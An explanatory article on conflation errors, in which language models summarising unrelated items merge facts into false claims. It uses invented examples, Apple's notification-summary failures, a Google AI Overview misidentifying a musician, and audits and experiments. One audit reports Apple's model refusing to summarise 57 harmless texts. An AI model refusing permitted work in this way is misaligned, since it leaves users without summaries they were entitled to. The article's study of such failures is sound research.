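# Conflation errors when language models summarise many short unrelated items together

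## What a conflation error is

A conflation error occurs when a language model summarising several texts combines facts from two or more of them into a claim that none of them supports. People use large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, to summarise batches of short, unrelated texts such as news alerts, support tickets or research abstracts. Apple's notification summaries are a familiar example. The iPhone feature collates missed alerts into a single message and then condenses it, according to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*.

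An *item* is one self-contained text in such a batch. A *grouped summary* is the single summary that a model writes from several items in the same prompt, and a *composite claim* is the false statement that a conflation error leaves in it. An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a phone receives five alerts from the town of Osten:

- (A) Marta Klein, mayor of Osten, resigns over a housing vote.
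- (B) Osten United coach Daniel Klein gets a ban for betting.
- (C) A fire at the Varga chemical plant injures 12.
- (D) Varga Foods recalls baby food.
- (E) Osten hospital opens a 30-bed ward.

A good grouped summary of these alerts keeps the events separate: "Mayor quits over housing vote; betting ban for coach; plant fire injures 12; baby food recall; new hospital ward." A conflated summary might begin "Mayor Klein resigns over betting." Every word of that sentence appears somewhere in the alerts, but the mayor quit over a housing vote, and it was a coach who was banned for betting.

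### One string of text

Software joins the five separate alerts on a user's phone into one string under an instruction, then splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the model usually takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts new ones from left to right, each conditioned on what came before. The line breaks and the letters (A) to (E) are also tokens. A model may well have learned to treat them as boundaries, but the architecture does not enforce them. After writing "Mayor Klein resigns over", the model can therefore continue with either "housing" or "betting".

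The mixing starts before the model writes anything. Attention lets the model's internal state at one token draw on its states at other tokens. Under ordinary "full" attention, the states for a passage depend on the text before it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation*, treat this as an efficiency problem, because a computer has to reprocess the same document whenever the text before it changes. For Osten, it means that the model's internal version of the baby food recall is slightly different when the item above it is about a chemical fire than it would be if that item were about a hospital opening.

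A model draws on earlier text to connect "she" in one sentence with "the mayor" in the sentence before, so this is not a defect in itself. Li and colleagues also tested a setup in which each block of text can attend only to itself, except the last block, typically the user's question, which can attend to everything. Without retraining, models perform badly this way. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, one small model's average score fell from about 40 to about 30 under a scheme of this kind. These models therefore rely on reading across the whole prompt, and whether facts stay attached to the right people depends on internal links that researchers call binding. Conflation is possible because the items share one string, but that doesn't show how often it happens.

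### Four ways to get Osten wrong

The summary line "Mayor Klein resigns over betting" merges two people, Marta and Daniel Klein, who share only a surname and a town. It attributes one person's disgrace to the other.

Real models make this error with even less to prompt it. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected summaries by ten models, some of them from passages that earlier dataset builders had made by placing two unrelated people of the same profession side by side. One passage mentioned "Hourglass", a song by the electronic duo Disclosure, and then *Hourglass*, an album by the singer James Taylor. GPT-4o's summary put the song on the album. Another passage, about the drummer of Rage Against the Machine, ended with a line on Rage, a German heavy metal band. Mistral-7B treated the two bands as one and wrongly claimed that the passage had called Rage Against the Machine German.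 These are about as close to the Osten case as published examples come, because the texts are unrelated but happen to share a name. They show that the error occurs but not how often, because Bao and colleagues deliberately kept the cases on which automatic detectors disagreed, and the models were mostly small ones from 2024.

In "Fire injures 30", the 30 is the hospital's number of beds, taken from another item. This error only requires a place in the sentence where a number fits, so the items don't need to share a name.

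"Varga recalls baby food after fire" is different, because no detail has moved from one item to another. The fire and the recall both happened, but the headline adds the word "after". Most readers will infer from it that smoke got into the baby food, though the alerts don't even show which event came first. The headline also treats a chemical plant and a food company as one firm called Varga, which may be correct but isn't stated in any alert.

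"Osten hospital reports 12 injured in plant fire" credits a statement to the wrong source. The injury count is correct, but the alerts mention the hospital only in connection with its new ward. This error is probably the hardest of the four to notice, since hospitals do report injuries. It would matter more in a digest of work messages, where one colleague's promise would be attributed to another.

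Summarisation researchers already had names for similar errors. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) sorted the mistakes in 2,250 machine summaries of single news articles into types. Under its scheme, the merged Kleins would be an entity error (the wrong participant, or a participant with the wrong attributes), and the Varga headline would be a discourse link error (a wrong causal or temporal link between two statements). On the longer summaries, the better models of the day made fewer mistakes about who did what, and a larger share of their remaining errors involved pronouns and links between statements. This evidence is old and comes from summaries of one article at a time, but it is a reason to take false causal links seriously too.

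The FRANK types don't show where the wrong piece came from. "Fire injures 30" and "fire injures 40" are the same type of error, but only the first is a conflation error, because the 30 comes from another item. The 40 occurs in no item, so it is an invention. "Osten hospital closes a 30-bed ward" is neither a conflation error nor an invention, since it only distorts a single item.

Borrowing and inventing are harder to tell apart than this suggests. A model might produce a wrong 30 by itself, and nobody could tell from the summary alone whether the 30-bed ward was a coincidence. One would have to remove the hospital alert, regenerate the summary many times, and see whether the 30s disappeared.

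### When joining is the job

Most research on summarising several texts concerns multi-document summarisation. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes this task as condensing topically related documents, in which the same fact recurs, sources disagree, and one sentence of the summary often draws on several documents. Suppose one newspaper reports that the Varga fire injured 12 people and another reports that it began in a storage hall. Neither article alone supports the sentence "A fire that began in a storage hall injured 12", but readers want a summary to combine the facts in this way.

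So "no item supports it" is the right test for Osten but not for that task. The sentences can have the same form in both cases. The difference is whether the facts concern the same thing, which the model has to determine before it joins them.

Guan's system shows how much the two tasks differ. It splits every document into small claims, merges equivalent claims from different documents, and attaches all their sources to the merged version. For statements with evidence in at least two documents, it recovered 64% of the sources, compared with 38% for the baseline. In this task, attaching more sources to each statement counts as progress. Merging by similarity alone is still risky, because software that measures similarity of meaning rates "30 killed" and "47 killed" as nearly identical. The system therefore merges two claims only if each implies the other. Without that check, the precision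 of the merging fell from 90 to 71.

Earlier work also tended to assume related input. Sentence fusion is the older name for building one summary sentence out of several source sentences, and *Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization* (2020) notes that most studies of it had started from similar sentences, where fusing removes repetition. In *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019) looked at how five systems fused pairs of sentences from one news article. Human judges found incorrect facts in 38.3% of the fused sentences. When a system placed a piece of one sentence next to a similar-sized piece of the other, 83% of the results were faithful to the article, compared with 53% when it swapped one description of a person or thing for another. Lebanoff and colleagues concluded that a summariser must identify which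 content can be merged as well as which content is important.

This is a small example of the Osten problem, but the numbers don't apply here because the systems are long obsolete and, unlike two random alerts, two sentences from one article have a decent chance of belonging together.

Real batches are also messier than Osten. A phone may hold three alerts about the fire and one about tennis, in which case the model should combine the three and leave the fourth alone. "Unrelated" describes pairs of items better than it describes batches. And some statements across unrelated items are perfectly fine: "Two people named Klein made news in Osten" appears in no alert, yet it is true of the set and gives neither Klein the other's facts. The condition that matters is narrower. Everything a claim states about one subject should have the backing of one item, which is *single-item support*. (Where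 several items really do concern the same subject, the condition has to loosen.)

### Faithful to what?

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its input, whether or not the input is true. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary of it that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful to the passage. Similarly, in the Osten example, if inspectors later found that smoke from the plant had spoiled the baby food, "Varga recalls baby food after fire" would be true. It would still be a conflation error, because nothing in the items the model summarised supported it.

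Researchers test for this by checking entailment, because comparing words doesn't show whether the source supports a claim. Afzal, Vladika and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them*, point out that "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and "Berlin is not the capital of Germany" overlap almost completely. A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text has to accept the statement too. In an entailment check, a model receives the source as the premise and the summary's claim as the hypothesis, and estimates whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found that entailment scores tracked human judgements of faithfulness better than standard overlap measures did.

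*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) uses symbols to distinguish two ways a claim can fail the check. For a reference text *R* and a claim *c*, *R* ⊨ *c* means that the text supports the claim, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that the text contradicts it. *R* ⊭ *c* is a much weaker condition than contradiction, since it means only that support is missing. A summary is unfaithful if it contains even one claim with *R* ⊭ *c*. Item C contradicts "Fire injures 30", whereas the Varga headline merely lacks support, so a check that looks only for contradictions will miss the headline.

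The same difference has muddled the field's oldest pair of labels. Unfaithful content goes by the name of hallucination, and Maynez and colleagues divided it by where the material came from. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material that is in the input. Extrinsic ones ignore the input and add something from outside. One of their intrinsic examples is a composite claim in all but name: from an article in which Boris Johnson was the current mayor of London and Sadiq Khan a likely candidate, a model produced "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Later authors kept the words and changed the dividing line. For Bao and colleagues, and for Valjakka and colleagues, intrinsic means that the source contradicts the claim, and extrinsic covers additions that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Conflation errors land differently under the two schemes:

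| Statement | What went wrong | Divided by origin (Maynez and colleagues) | Divided by contradiction (Valjakka and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mayor Klein resigns over betting" | joins A and B | intrinsic | intrinsic |
| "Fire injures 30" | joins C and E | intrinsic | intrinsic |
| "Varga recalls baby food after fire" | joins C and D | intrinsic | extrinsic |
| "Osten hospital reports 12 injured in plant fire" | joins C and E | intrinsic | extrinsic |
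| "Osten hospital closes a 30-bed ward" | distorts E | intrinsic | intrinsic |
| "Deputy mayor takes over in Osten" | invention | extrinsic | extrinsic |

Neither scheme separates conflation from other errors. Under the first, every conflation error is intrinsic, but so is a plain misreading of one item. Under the second, a conflation error can be intrinsic or extrinsic. A published rate of "intrinsic hallucination" therefore can't be used as a rate of conflation under either definition. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes a similar point about hallucination benchmarks in general, whose results differ partly because they define hallucination differently.

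"Amalgamated hallucination" is a closer term, but papers use it in different senses. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, uses it for wrongly combining several facts or conditions from a single prompt, which is close to conflation. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) uses it for merging unrelated information into one response, such as advice to rub insulin on the skin, which combines insulin therapy with antibiotic ointment. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) uses it for cases where a prompt sets two conditions and the model continues as if the prompt contained only the one that dominates its training data. The true statements the model mixes in those cases come from its training, whereas in a conflation error they come from the prompt.

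### True parts, false whole

Checking a whole sentence at once is crude, because one sentence can be partly right. *FActScore (2023)* made a smaller unit popular, the *atomic fact*, a short statement that carries one piece of information. A program splits the text into atomic facts and checks each against a knowledge source. The score is the share that pass. If *A* is the list of atomic facts in a text and *C* the source,

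score = (number of facts in *A* that *C* supports) ÷ (number of facts in *A*).

A slightly longer composite claim, "Mayor Klein resigned and got a ban for betting", splits into three atomic facts: Klein is the mayor, Klein resigned, and Klein got a ban for betting. When all five alerts together are the source, item A supports the first two facts and item B supports the third, so the sentence scores three out of three even though it falsely says the mayor was banned for betting. This is *pooled support*, in which each fact is supported by some item but no single item supports them all. The same sentence scores two out of three against item A alone and one out of three against item B alone.

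Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found the same error in a biography of "Dick Hanley" written by a Llama model. The biography gives his birth year as 1936, which is correct for a swimmer of that name, and his death year as 1970, which is correct for a man from American football. Wikipedia supports every atomic fact in the paragraph, so it scores 100% even though the person it describes never existed. Chiang and Lee trace the failure to the assumption, built into such scores, that a text is true if each of its claims is true.

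Whether the error is caught depends largely on how the program splits the sentence. If it writes out "Marta Klein got a ban for betting", item B no longer supports the fact and the error is caught, provided the program picks the right Klein (for the two Hanleys, a full name wouldn't have helped). "Mayor Klein resigns over betting" is easier to catch than the wordier version, because no item says that betting was the reason for the resignation. "Varga recalls baby food after fire" may or may not be caught. If the program splits it into "Varga recalled baby food" and "there was a fire", both parts pass, because the split drops "after", the only word that was wrong.

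## Reported cases in news alerts and AI search answers

The Osten alerts are invented, but iPhones have produced summaries of the same form since autumn 2024. Apple's feature, part of Apple Intelligence, groups notifications by app, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion*. The widely reported errors came from news apps. Their alerts cover whatever happened that day, so a summary of them usually combines unrelated items, whereas alerts from a chat app mostly belong to one conversation.

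### The false alerts

Fowler (2025), a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, reviewed an early version of the software in summer 2024 and reviewed it again when Apple released it widely in October. Both times he noticed that it sometimes got the facts of an alert wrong. In one summary, Donald Trump had endorsed Tim Walz, a Democrat, for president.

On 21 November 2024, an iPhone condensed three *New York Times* alerts into a line that began "Netanyahu arrested" and continued with two unrelated American stories about the actor Jussie Smollett and the politician Matt Gaetz. A journalist at the investigative website ProPublica drew attention to the summary on the social network Bluesky, according to the BBC News article *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot of the summary.

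The BBC complained about a summary of its own alerts that appeared in December, days after Apple's summary feature reached the UK. The summary, shown under the BBC's name, began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the New York killing of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive, but he had not shot himself. The rest of the summary, on Syria and South Korea, was accurate. Apple declined to comment, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders urged the company to withdraw news summaries altogether.

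Two more false alerts followed on one Friday in early January 2025. Some users of the BBC News app read that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, hours before he played the final. Later that day, some users of the BBC Sport app read "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish, and the story was about somebody else. The darts item in the same BBC Sport summary was correct, with Littler still to face Michael van Gerwen in the final.

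This time Apple replied that the feature was in beta, that user feedback was helping to improve it, and that an update in the coming weeks would show more clearly when a text was a summary. The BBC wanted more than a label, and its spokesperson said the summaries in some cases "completely contradict" the original content, according to City AM's *Apple to fix AI tools after being accused of ‘misleading’ headlines*. Tangermann's *Apple’s AI Is Constantly Butchering Huge News Stories* reports that Vincent Berthier of Reporters Without Borders objected that a label leaves users to work out for themselves whether the information is true.

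In mid-January Fowler received a summary of *Washington Post* alerts containing false claims that Pete Hegseth, Trump's nominee for defence secretary, had lost his job and that the Senate had already confirmed Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio to their cabinet posts. The next day Apple released a test version of iOS 18.3 that switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps. Other apps kept them, now in italics and with a clearer notice about unexpected results.

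### Which of them joined two items

Determining whether any of these cases was a conflation error requires the original alerts, but for most cases only the general story behind the alert is on record.

| False statement | What is known of the original | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Netanyahu arrested | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest | Distorts one item |
| Littler won the championship | He had won the semi-final | Distorts one item |
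| Nadal, "Brazilian", came out as gay | A story about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian tennis player | Merges two people, but perhaps within one item |
| Mangione shot himself | Alert not recovered | Cannot be classified |
| Hegseth fired | An Associated Press story that reported no such thing | Cannot be classified |
| Bondi and Rubio confirmed | Alerts not recovered | Probably distorts, but uncertain |
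| Trump endorsed Walz | Alert not recovered | Cannot be classified |

None of the seven cases is a confirmed conflation error, although people often cite them as examples of a model mixing up the news. Several look more like shortening errors. A warrant became an arrest, a semi-final became a title, and two nominees became confirmed officials. In each case the summary described a later stage than the story had reached. A model could make this mistake with only one alert to summarise if it had to fit a long headline into three or four words.

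The neighbouring alerts may still have played some part. The same removal test as for the 30-bed ward in Osten could show whether they did. The BBC published a screenshot of three original News alerts, presumably the ones behind the Littler summary, so someone could at least try the test on that summary.

The Nadal summary is the case most like the merged Kleins. It attaches Nadal's name to Reis da Silva's nationality and coming out. HotHardware's *Apple Intelligence Under Fire For Bungling More News Headlines, Apple Responds* attributes the error to a story that also involved Nadal, but gives no source. If the alert named both men, the model confused two people within one item. If Nadal's name came from another tennis alert in the stack, this was a true conflation error. It is also possible that no alert mentioned him and the model invented the connection, supplying a famous tennis player's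 name from its training. The published summary doesn't show which of these happened, because its only other part is about darts.

The Mangione error could have come from a single alert. The case against him was about a shooting, and a model could have kept the verb but dropped the victim. As summarised, neither of the other stories involved anyone being shot. But the stack could also have included two alerts about Mangione, in which case it would have been legitimate to combine some of their information.

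The *Washington Post* summary is the most frustrating case because it had several errors at once. Fowler wrote on Bluesky that it got every fact wrong. According to Tangermann, it named Fox News, Hegseth's former employer, as the company that had fired him. Fast Company Middle East's *It's time for Apple to press pause on its AI news summaries* mentions another part of the summary, about Trump's tariff policies. The stack of alerts therefore held several political stories from one week, involving some of the same nominees. One would expect facts to move between such items, but nobody can tell whether they did without the wording of the alerts.

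### Why the cases give no error rate

The reports show that false summaries reached ordinary users under the names of major news organisations and kept appearing for about two months. They don't show how often this happened, because nobody outside Apple knows how many summaries the phones produced or how many were wrong. Apple had not disclosed how many complaints users sent in.

Publishers can't count these errors because they don't see the summaries their readers receive. As the BBC pointed out, most people's summaries are probably unique, since each phone condenses whatever combination of alerts has arrived on it. A newsroom learns of a mistake only when someone shares a screenshot.

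The three false BBC summaries had eight parts between them, three of which were false, but this can't be treated as an error rate because people share the summaries that are wrong. The selection probably also favours errors about public figures such as Netanyahu or Nadal, since anyone can check those claims against the day's news. If a phone mixed up two colleagues, only the people in that conversation could notice, and no newspaper would write about it. The public record therefore doesn't show whether conflation errors in private messages are common or rare.

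In 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*, from autumn 2025, the reviewer recalls seeing about one inaccurate summary a week across all his apps under the older software, and none in the months since Apple restored the news summaries. He doesn't say how many summaries he read each week or how carefully he compared them with the originals.

### The feature since its return

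Apple restored summaries for news and entertainment apps in iOS 26, in September 2025. Users can now turn them on separately for news and entertainment apps, communication and social apps, and all other apps. Those who turn them on for news and entertainment see a red warning that summarising "may change the meaning of the original headlines", according to Ars Technica, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*. The summaries are also labelled.

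The 9to5Mac reviewer searched for new scandals in the first month after the feature returned and found none, even though many more people owned a phone that could run it. Better models could explain this, and he thought the accuracy had improved. But the novelty had also worn off, and users who have clicked past a red warning may be less likely to post a screenshot.

The feature is still available in late 2026. Apple released its new generation of software on 14 September, and iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026) list no change to news summaries. They do list a new feature based on the same idea, which lets the phone combine related alerts from several household devices into one notification. Apple's current guide to its Vision Pro headset also still describes summaries of "long or stacked notifications".

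The model behind notification summaries has changed more than the feature itself. Apple announced a third generation of its models in June 2026. Its own graders preferred the new small on-device model to the 2025 version on 45.6% of general text prompts, and preferred the 2025 version on 23.3%. Apple's published results for individual features cover synthetic voices and dictation, but include no accuracy figure for notification summaries.

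Lane (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally got smart*, argues that Apple never claimed to have fixed the accuracy of its notification summaries. Lane offers no tests, and she writes for Courier, which sells notification software and has an interest in making companies worry about this. She says developers can tag their notifications to show which ones belong together, and warns that the phone may otherwise group unrelated alerts. Developers can therefore influence which items share a prompt, but they can't opt out of the summary or tell the model how to write it.

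### Two audits of Apple's on-device model

Screenshots can't show how often a model makes errors, but one can estimate this by giving it a fixed set of texts and counting the errors. Apple lets outside developers call its on-device model, which has about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), few enough to run on a phone. Two groups have used that access to test it.

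*On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the non-profit AI Forensics, is a study of social bias, but one of its tests is directly relevant to attaching facts to the wrong person. The test used 900 short scenarios that didn't specify which person a fact applied to. In one, which The Decoder reproduces in *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, one of two clients tested positive, and Apple's model wrote that it was the gay client. In another, one of two panellists doesn't know the topic, and the summary identified this person as the one of short stature.

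The model invented such an association in 15% of the scenarios. Gemma3-1B, an open Google model with a third as many parameters, did so in 6% on the same texts, so size alone doesn't explain the errors.

Of the Apple model's invented associations, 72% followed a stereotype, compared with about half if it had picked between the two people at random. Gemma's share was 59%, which could easily be chance with only about 54 errors. AI Forensics also ran more than 70,000 scenarios with two people of different professions and an ambiguous "he" or "she". Apple's model tied the pronoun to one of the two in 77% of summaries, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. If conflation errors follow the same pattern, the false combinations will tend to be believable and therefore harder to catch, though the audit didn't test this.

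AppleInsider stressed that the researchers had made their inputs ambiguous on purpose, which is a fair point because the 15% rate may be too high for ordinary news alerts. Most alerts make clear who did what, and a model that guesses when the text is ambiguous may still copy correctly when it is clear. The 15% also measures confusion within an item rather than between items, since both people appear in the same text. The tendency is still relevant to summaries of several items. Given two people and a fact not clearly tied to either, the model sometimes attached the fact to one of them when it should have left the matter open.

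The other, broader audit, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026), tested the Apple model's summaries of 310 texts drawn from emails, news, technical questions and answers, and machine-learning news. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the source supported each summary. It passed 86.2% of the Apple model's summaries. The pass rates for three other small models on the same texts were 81.3% for Gemma-3-4B, 74.3% for Llama-3.2-3B and 68.1% for Ministral-3B.

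The Apple model also refused to summarise 57 of the 310 texts (18.4%), although all of them were harmless. The other models refused none. Switching on Apple's more permissive setting changed the outcome for only one text. With 57 refusals, at most 253 texts can have received a summary, and the model's 86.2% score corresponds to 218 grounded summaries out of those 253. That means only about 70% of all 310 texts received a grounded summary, which is lower than the scores for Gemma and Llama. Whether the Apple model ranks first or third depends on how much a missing summary matters to the user, though in a news alert a missing summary is surely better than a false one.

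Roughly one summary in seven was therefore not grounded. This figure covers every kind of departure from the source, so it does not measure conflation separately, and the audit reports no test with stacks of alerts. The figure also depends on an automatic judge whose verdicts no person checked. A second model, used as a check, gave the same verdict in 88% of cases, but the 12% disagreement rate is almost as large as the failure rate itself.

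Neither audit tested exactly what iPhone users see. Pandey and colleagues point out that developers get the general base model, while Apple's reported results come from private versions with extra training for tasks such as summarising. Apple's notification summaries could be better than either audit suggests, and outsiders can't check. The Decoder's headline about millions of devices goes beyond what the experiment tested. Pandey and colleagues also didn't record which version of the operating system they used, so it is unclear which generation of the model they tested.

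Another result from this audit helps explain why the case reports are so patchy. Pandey and colleagues compared 858 right and 2,161 wrong short answers, all of which the model had given with high stated confidence, on 15 features a user could see, such as length, readability and hedging words. A classifier using these features to separate right answers from wrong ones scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These were answers to questions, not summaries, but if false summaries are equally inconspicuous, readers will notice only those that clash with something they already know.

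The paper does describe a remedy for question answering, which is to have the model answer five times and withhold the answer if the five disagree. On trivia, this cut confident wrong answers from 57.3% to 4.9%, but the model then answered only 28.2% of the questions. The paper reports no test of this method on summaries, where five versions will differ in wording even if all of them are right.

### A search answer that merged two people

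The clearest reported merger of two real people comes from Google's AI Overviews, the short machine-written answers that appear above ordinary search results. In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after finding an overview that wrongly described him as a convicted sex offender.

The convictions belonged to another man. According to the Lethbridge Herald (2025), MacIsaac said he later learned that the material came from online articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Godin, in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation*, places that man in Newfoundland. The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026) also describes a mix-up of MacIsaac's details with the other man's criminal record.

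This is the same error as in the Klein case, with far worse consequences. The two Kleins were in the same batch by chance, whereas a search engine routinely brings namesakes together because it collects pages that match the name in the query. The rate of this error in search answers, if it were known, would therefore probably overstate the risk for a random batch of alerts.

It is also unclear which step failed. The system may have collected articles about both men and blended them, which would be a conflation error in the strict sense. Or it may have collected articles only about the other man and assumed they were about the person in the query, in which case the summary could have been accurate to its sources but wrong about whom they described. Google Canada said at the time that the company uses such mistakes to improve the system when online content is misinterpreted, which is too general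 to settle the question. Controlled tests with shared names can separate the two explanations, because the experimenter decides which texts the model receives.

MacIsaac lost a booking because of the merged claim, and the First Nation apologised to him publicly. He told The Canadian Press that he had feared for his safety when he went on stage a few days later, and that he didn't know how long people would associate him with the label. The complaints about Apple's alerts were mostly about the credibility of news organisations, but in this case an organiser believed the summary and acted on it.

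In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice for $1.5 million. His statement of claim, quoted by the radio station CKOM, alleged that Google was liable for the overview's "defective design" and knew or should have known that it could return false information. He also alleged that Google had never apologised, though he had said in December that it had. The court did not rule on these allegations. MacIsaac ended the suit with a notice of discontinuance on 29 July, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026).

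## Experiments that put unrelated items in one prompt

An experimenter knows exactly what is in the prompt, unlike someone studying the reported cases, and can swap one item for another to see how the output changes. Several research groups ran experiments like this in 2026 with computer activity, security reports, social media comments and scientific abstracts. None asked a model for a digest of unrelated alerts, so their results apply only partly to the Osten case.

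### Summaries of an interrupted workday

The experiment closest to grouped summarisation comes from desktop logging. In *FOCAL*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a program that turns screenshots of someone's computer into a written log of what they worked on. People switch between tasks, so the screenshots might show photo editing, then a few minutes of YouTube, then photo editing again. The log should put each action under the right task, much as a summary of the Osten alerts should not attribute the coach's ban to the mayor.

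Their test set, DesktopBench, has 420 sessions assembled from 2,572 existing screenshots, mostly of design and video software. In 320 sessions, the user works on two to four tasks. In the other 100, the user works on a long creative task, interrupts it to browse YouTube, and then returns to it. Sessions average about 17 actions. To make the reference summaries, Yin and colleagues had GPT-5 describe the screenshots, then grouped the descriptions by task, using assignments made by human annotators.

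They compared three ways of writing the log, all with the same small model of eight billion parameters:

- The undivided baseline describes every screenshot by itself, strings the descriptions together in order of time, and has the model write one summary of the whole list.
- FOCAL first assigns each action to a task, going only by the names of the app and the window. It keeps separate notes for each task and summarises each set of notes by itself.
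- A variant with shared memory assigns the tasks in the same way, but the model can draw on notes from all tasks while it describes a new screenshot.

On the 100 interrupted sessions, they scored as follows:

| System | Task accuracy | Key information recall | GPT-5's grade (1 to 5) | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided baseline | 0.03 | 0.53 | 2.92 | 0.855 |
| Shared memory | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.45 | 0.852 |
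| Separate memories (FOCAL) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 4.12 | 0.854 |

The baseline's task accuracy of 0.03 is weak evidence of mixing, although it is the most striking number. Task accuracy measures only how often the log had the right number of tasks. Every interrupted session had two tasks, and the baseline logged two in 3 sessions out of 100. It probably counted the return to the creative task as a new task, since it broke a three-task workflow into many short pieces in the one session that Yin and colleagues show in detail. Splitting one task into several is close to the opposite of conflation. On the 320 other sessions, the baseline got the number right 72% of the time, slightly more often than FOCAL (69%).

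Key information recall is more relevant. A judge model goes through the key points of the reference summary and sorts each one as correct (*c*), attributed to the wrong task (*w*) or missing (*m*). The score is

recall = *c* ÷ (*c* + 2*w* + *m*),

so a misplaced point costs more than a missing one. With separate memories the score was 0.80, and with the shared memory it was 0.30, although both versions counted the tasks about equally well. The only planned difference between them was whether the model could read notes on one task while describing a screenshot from another. This is the study's best evidence that unrelated text in the prompt can spoil a summary. It also suggests that the damage can happen early, in the notes, before the model writes any summary.

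The score still isn't a rate of conflation, because Yin and colleagues don't report *w* and *m* separately. Suppose a session has 20 key points. A log with 6 correct and 14 omitted scores 0.30, and so does a log with 9 correct, 10 under the wrong task and 1 omitted.

Sharing a memory didn't always hurt recall, either. In one comparison on the 320 multi-task sessions, the model used a shared memory and described every screenshot without first assigning it to a task. Its recall was 0.66, compared with FOCAL's 0.61, but it used more than two and a half times as many tokens. FOCAL looks at only about five screenshots per session, so perhaps notes from other tasks do most harm when the model has little other information. GPT-5 still graded the logs from separate memories higher, at 4.16 against 3.47.

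The BERTScore column shows how such mixing could go unnoticed. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are by comparing numerical representations of their words in context, so it tolerates paraphrase better than a count of shared words does. On the interrupted sessions, the three systems were within 0.003 of each other. On the 320 other sessions, the undivided baseline scored higher than FOCAL (0.866 against 0.857). Yin and colleagues explain that a summary can mix up its tasks and still closely resemble the reference summaries joined end to end. Much as with pooled support, the right details are all present, and the score hardly depends on which task they appear under.

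### Sentences from another report

In *ARBITRA*, Jin and Shin (2026) tested several models on a routine computer security job, in which an analyst reads a report on an attack and lists the attackers' techniques under the standard names in a catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. They used 31 reports for which human annotators had already marked the correct techniques. They then scattered sentences from unrelated reports through each report and ran the test again. The correct list stayed the same, so any technique that a model picked up from an added sentence counted as an error.

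| System | Precision, original report | Precision, mixed report | Relative loss of precision | Recall, original to mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.341 | 0.286 | 16.1% | 0.510 to 0.446 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.335 | 0.278 | 17.0% | 0.561 to 0.504 |
| Model trained to quote its evidence | 0.605 | 0.502 | 17.0% | 0.500 to 0.517 |
| ARBITRA | 0.722 | 0.657 | 9.0% | 0.635 to 0.551 |

Precision is the share of the listed techniques that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct techniques that a model lists. Of every 100 techniques that GPT-5.5 listed, about 34 were correct on the original reports and about 28 on the mixed ones, so about two-thirds were wrong even without mixing. Its recall fell too, and listing fewer of the correct techniques lowers precision somewhat by itself. Techniques borrowed from the wrong report therefore can't explain all of the 17% drop in precision.

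For comparison, Jin and Shin also inserted invented statements that linked the attackers to techniques they hadn't used. These reduced GPT-5.4's precision by 16.7% and GPT-5.5's by 20.6%. Real sentences from another report reduced precision nearly as much.

The model in the third row of the table lost as much precision as GPT-5.5, even though Jin and Shin had trained it to accept a technique only if it could quote an exact phrase from the report as evidence. Its recall rose slightly. Jin and Shin think the foreign sentences supplied genuine-looking phrases to quote. A quotation shows that a phrase is somewhere in the prompt, but not that it belongs to the right item, so requiring quotations may not prevent conflation. Their system, ARBITRA, uses three such specialised models to generate arguments for and against each disputed technique, and it lost about half as much precision.

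This test is harder than a stack of alerts because no label or line break showed where the foreign sentences came from, and a careful human reader might also have mistaken some of them for part of the report. But it is easier in that Jin and Shin inserted only sentences to which the annotators had attached no technique, whereas each alert on a phone reports its own event. The sample is also small, and they give no margins of error for this comparison, so the figures are better evidence that foreign text does harm than of how much harm it does.

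### Verdicts that depend on the neighbours

The most detailed experiment on unrelated items is about the labels models assign. Companies that use models to moderate comments or grade answers often save money by batching, or putting many items in one prompt and asking for a verdict on each. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked whether the verdict on an item depends on the others in the batch.

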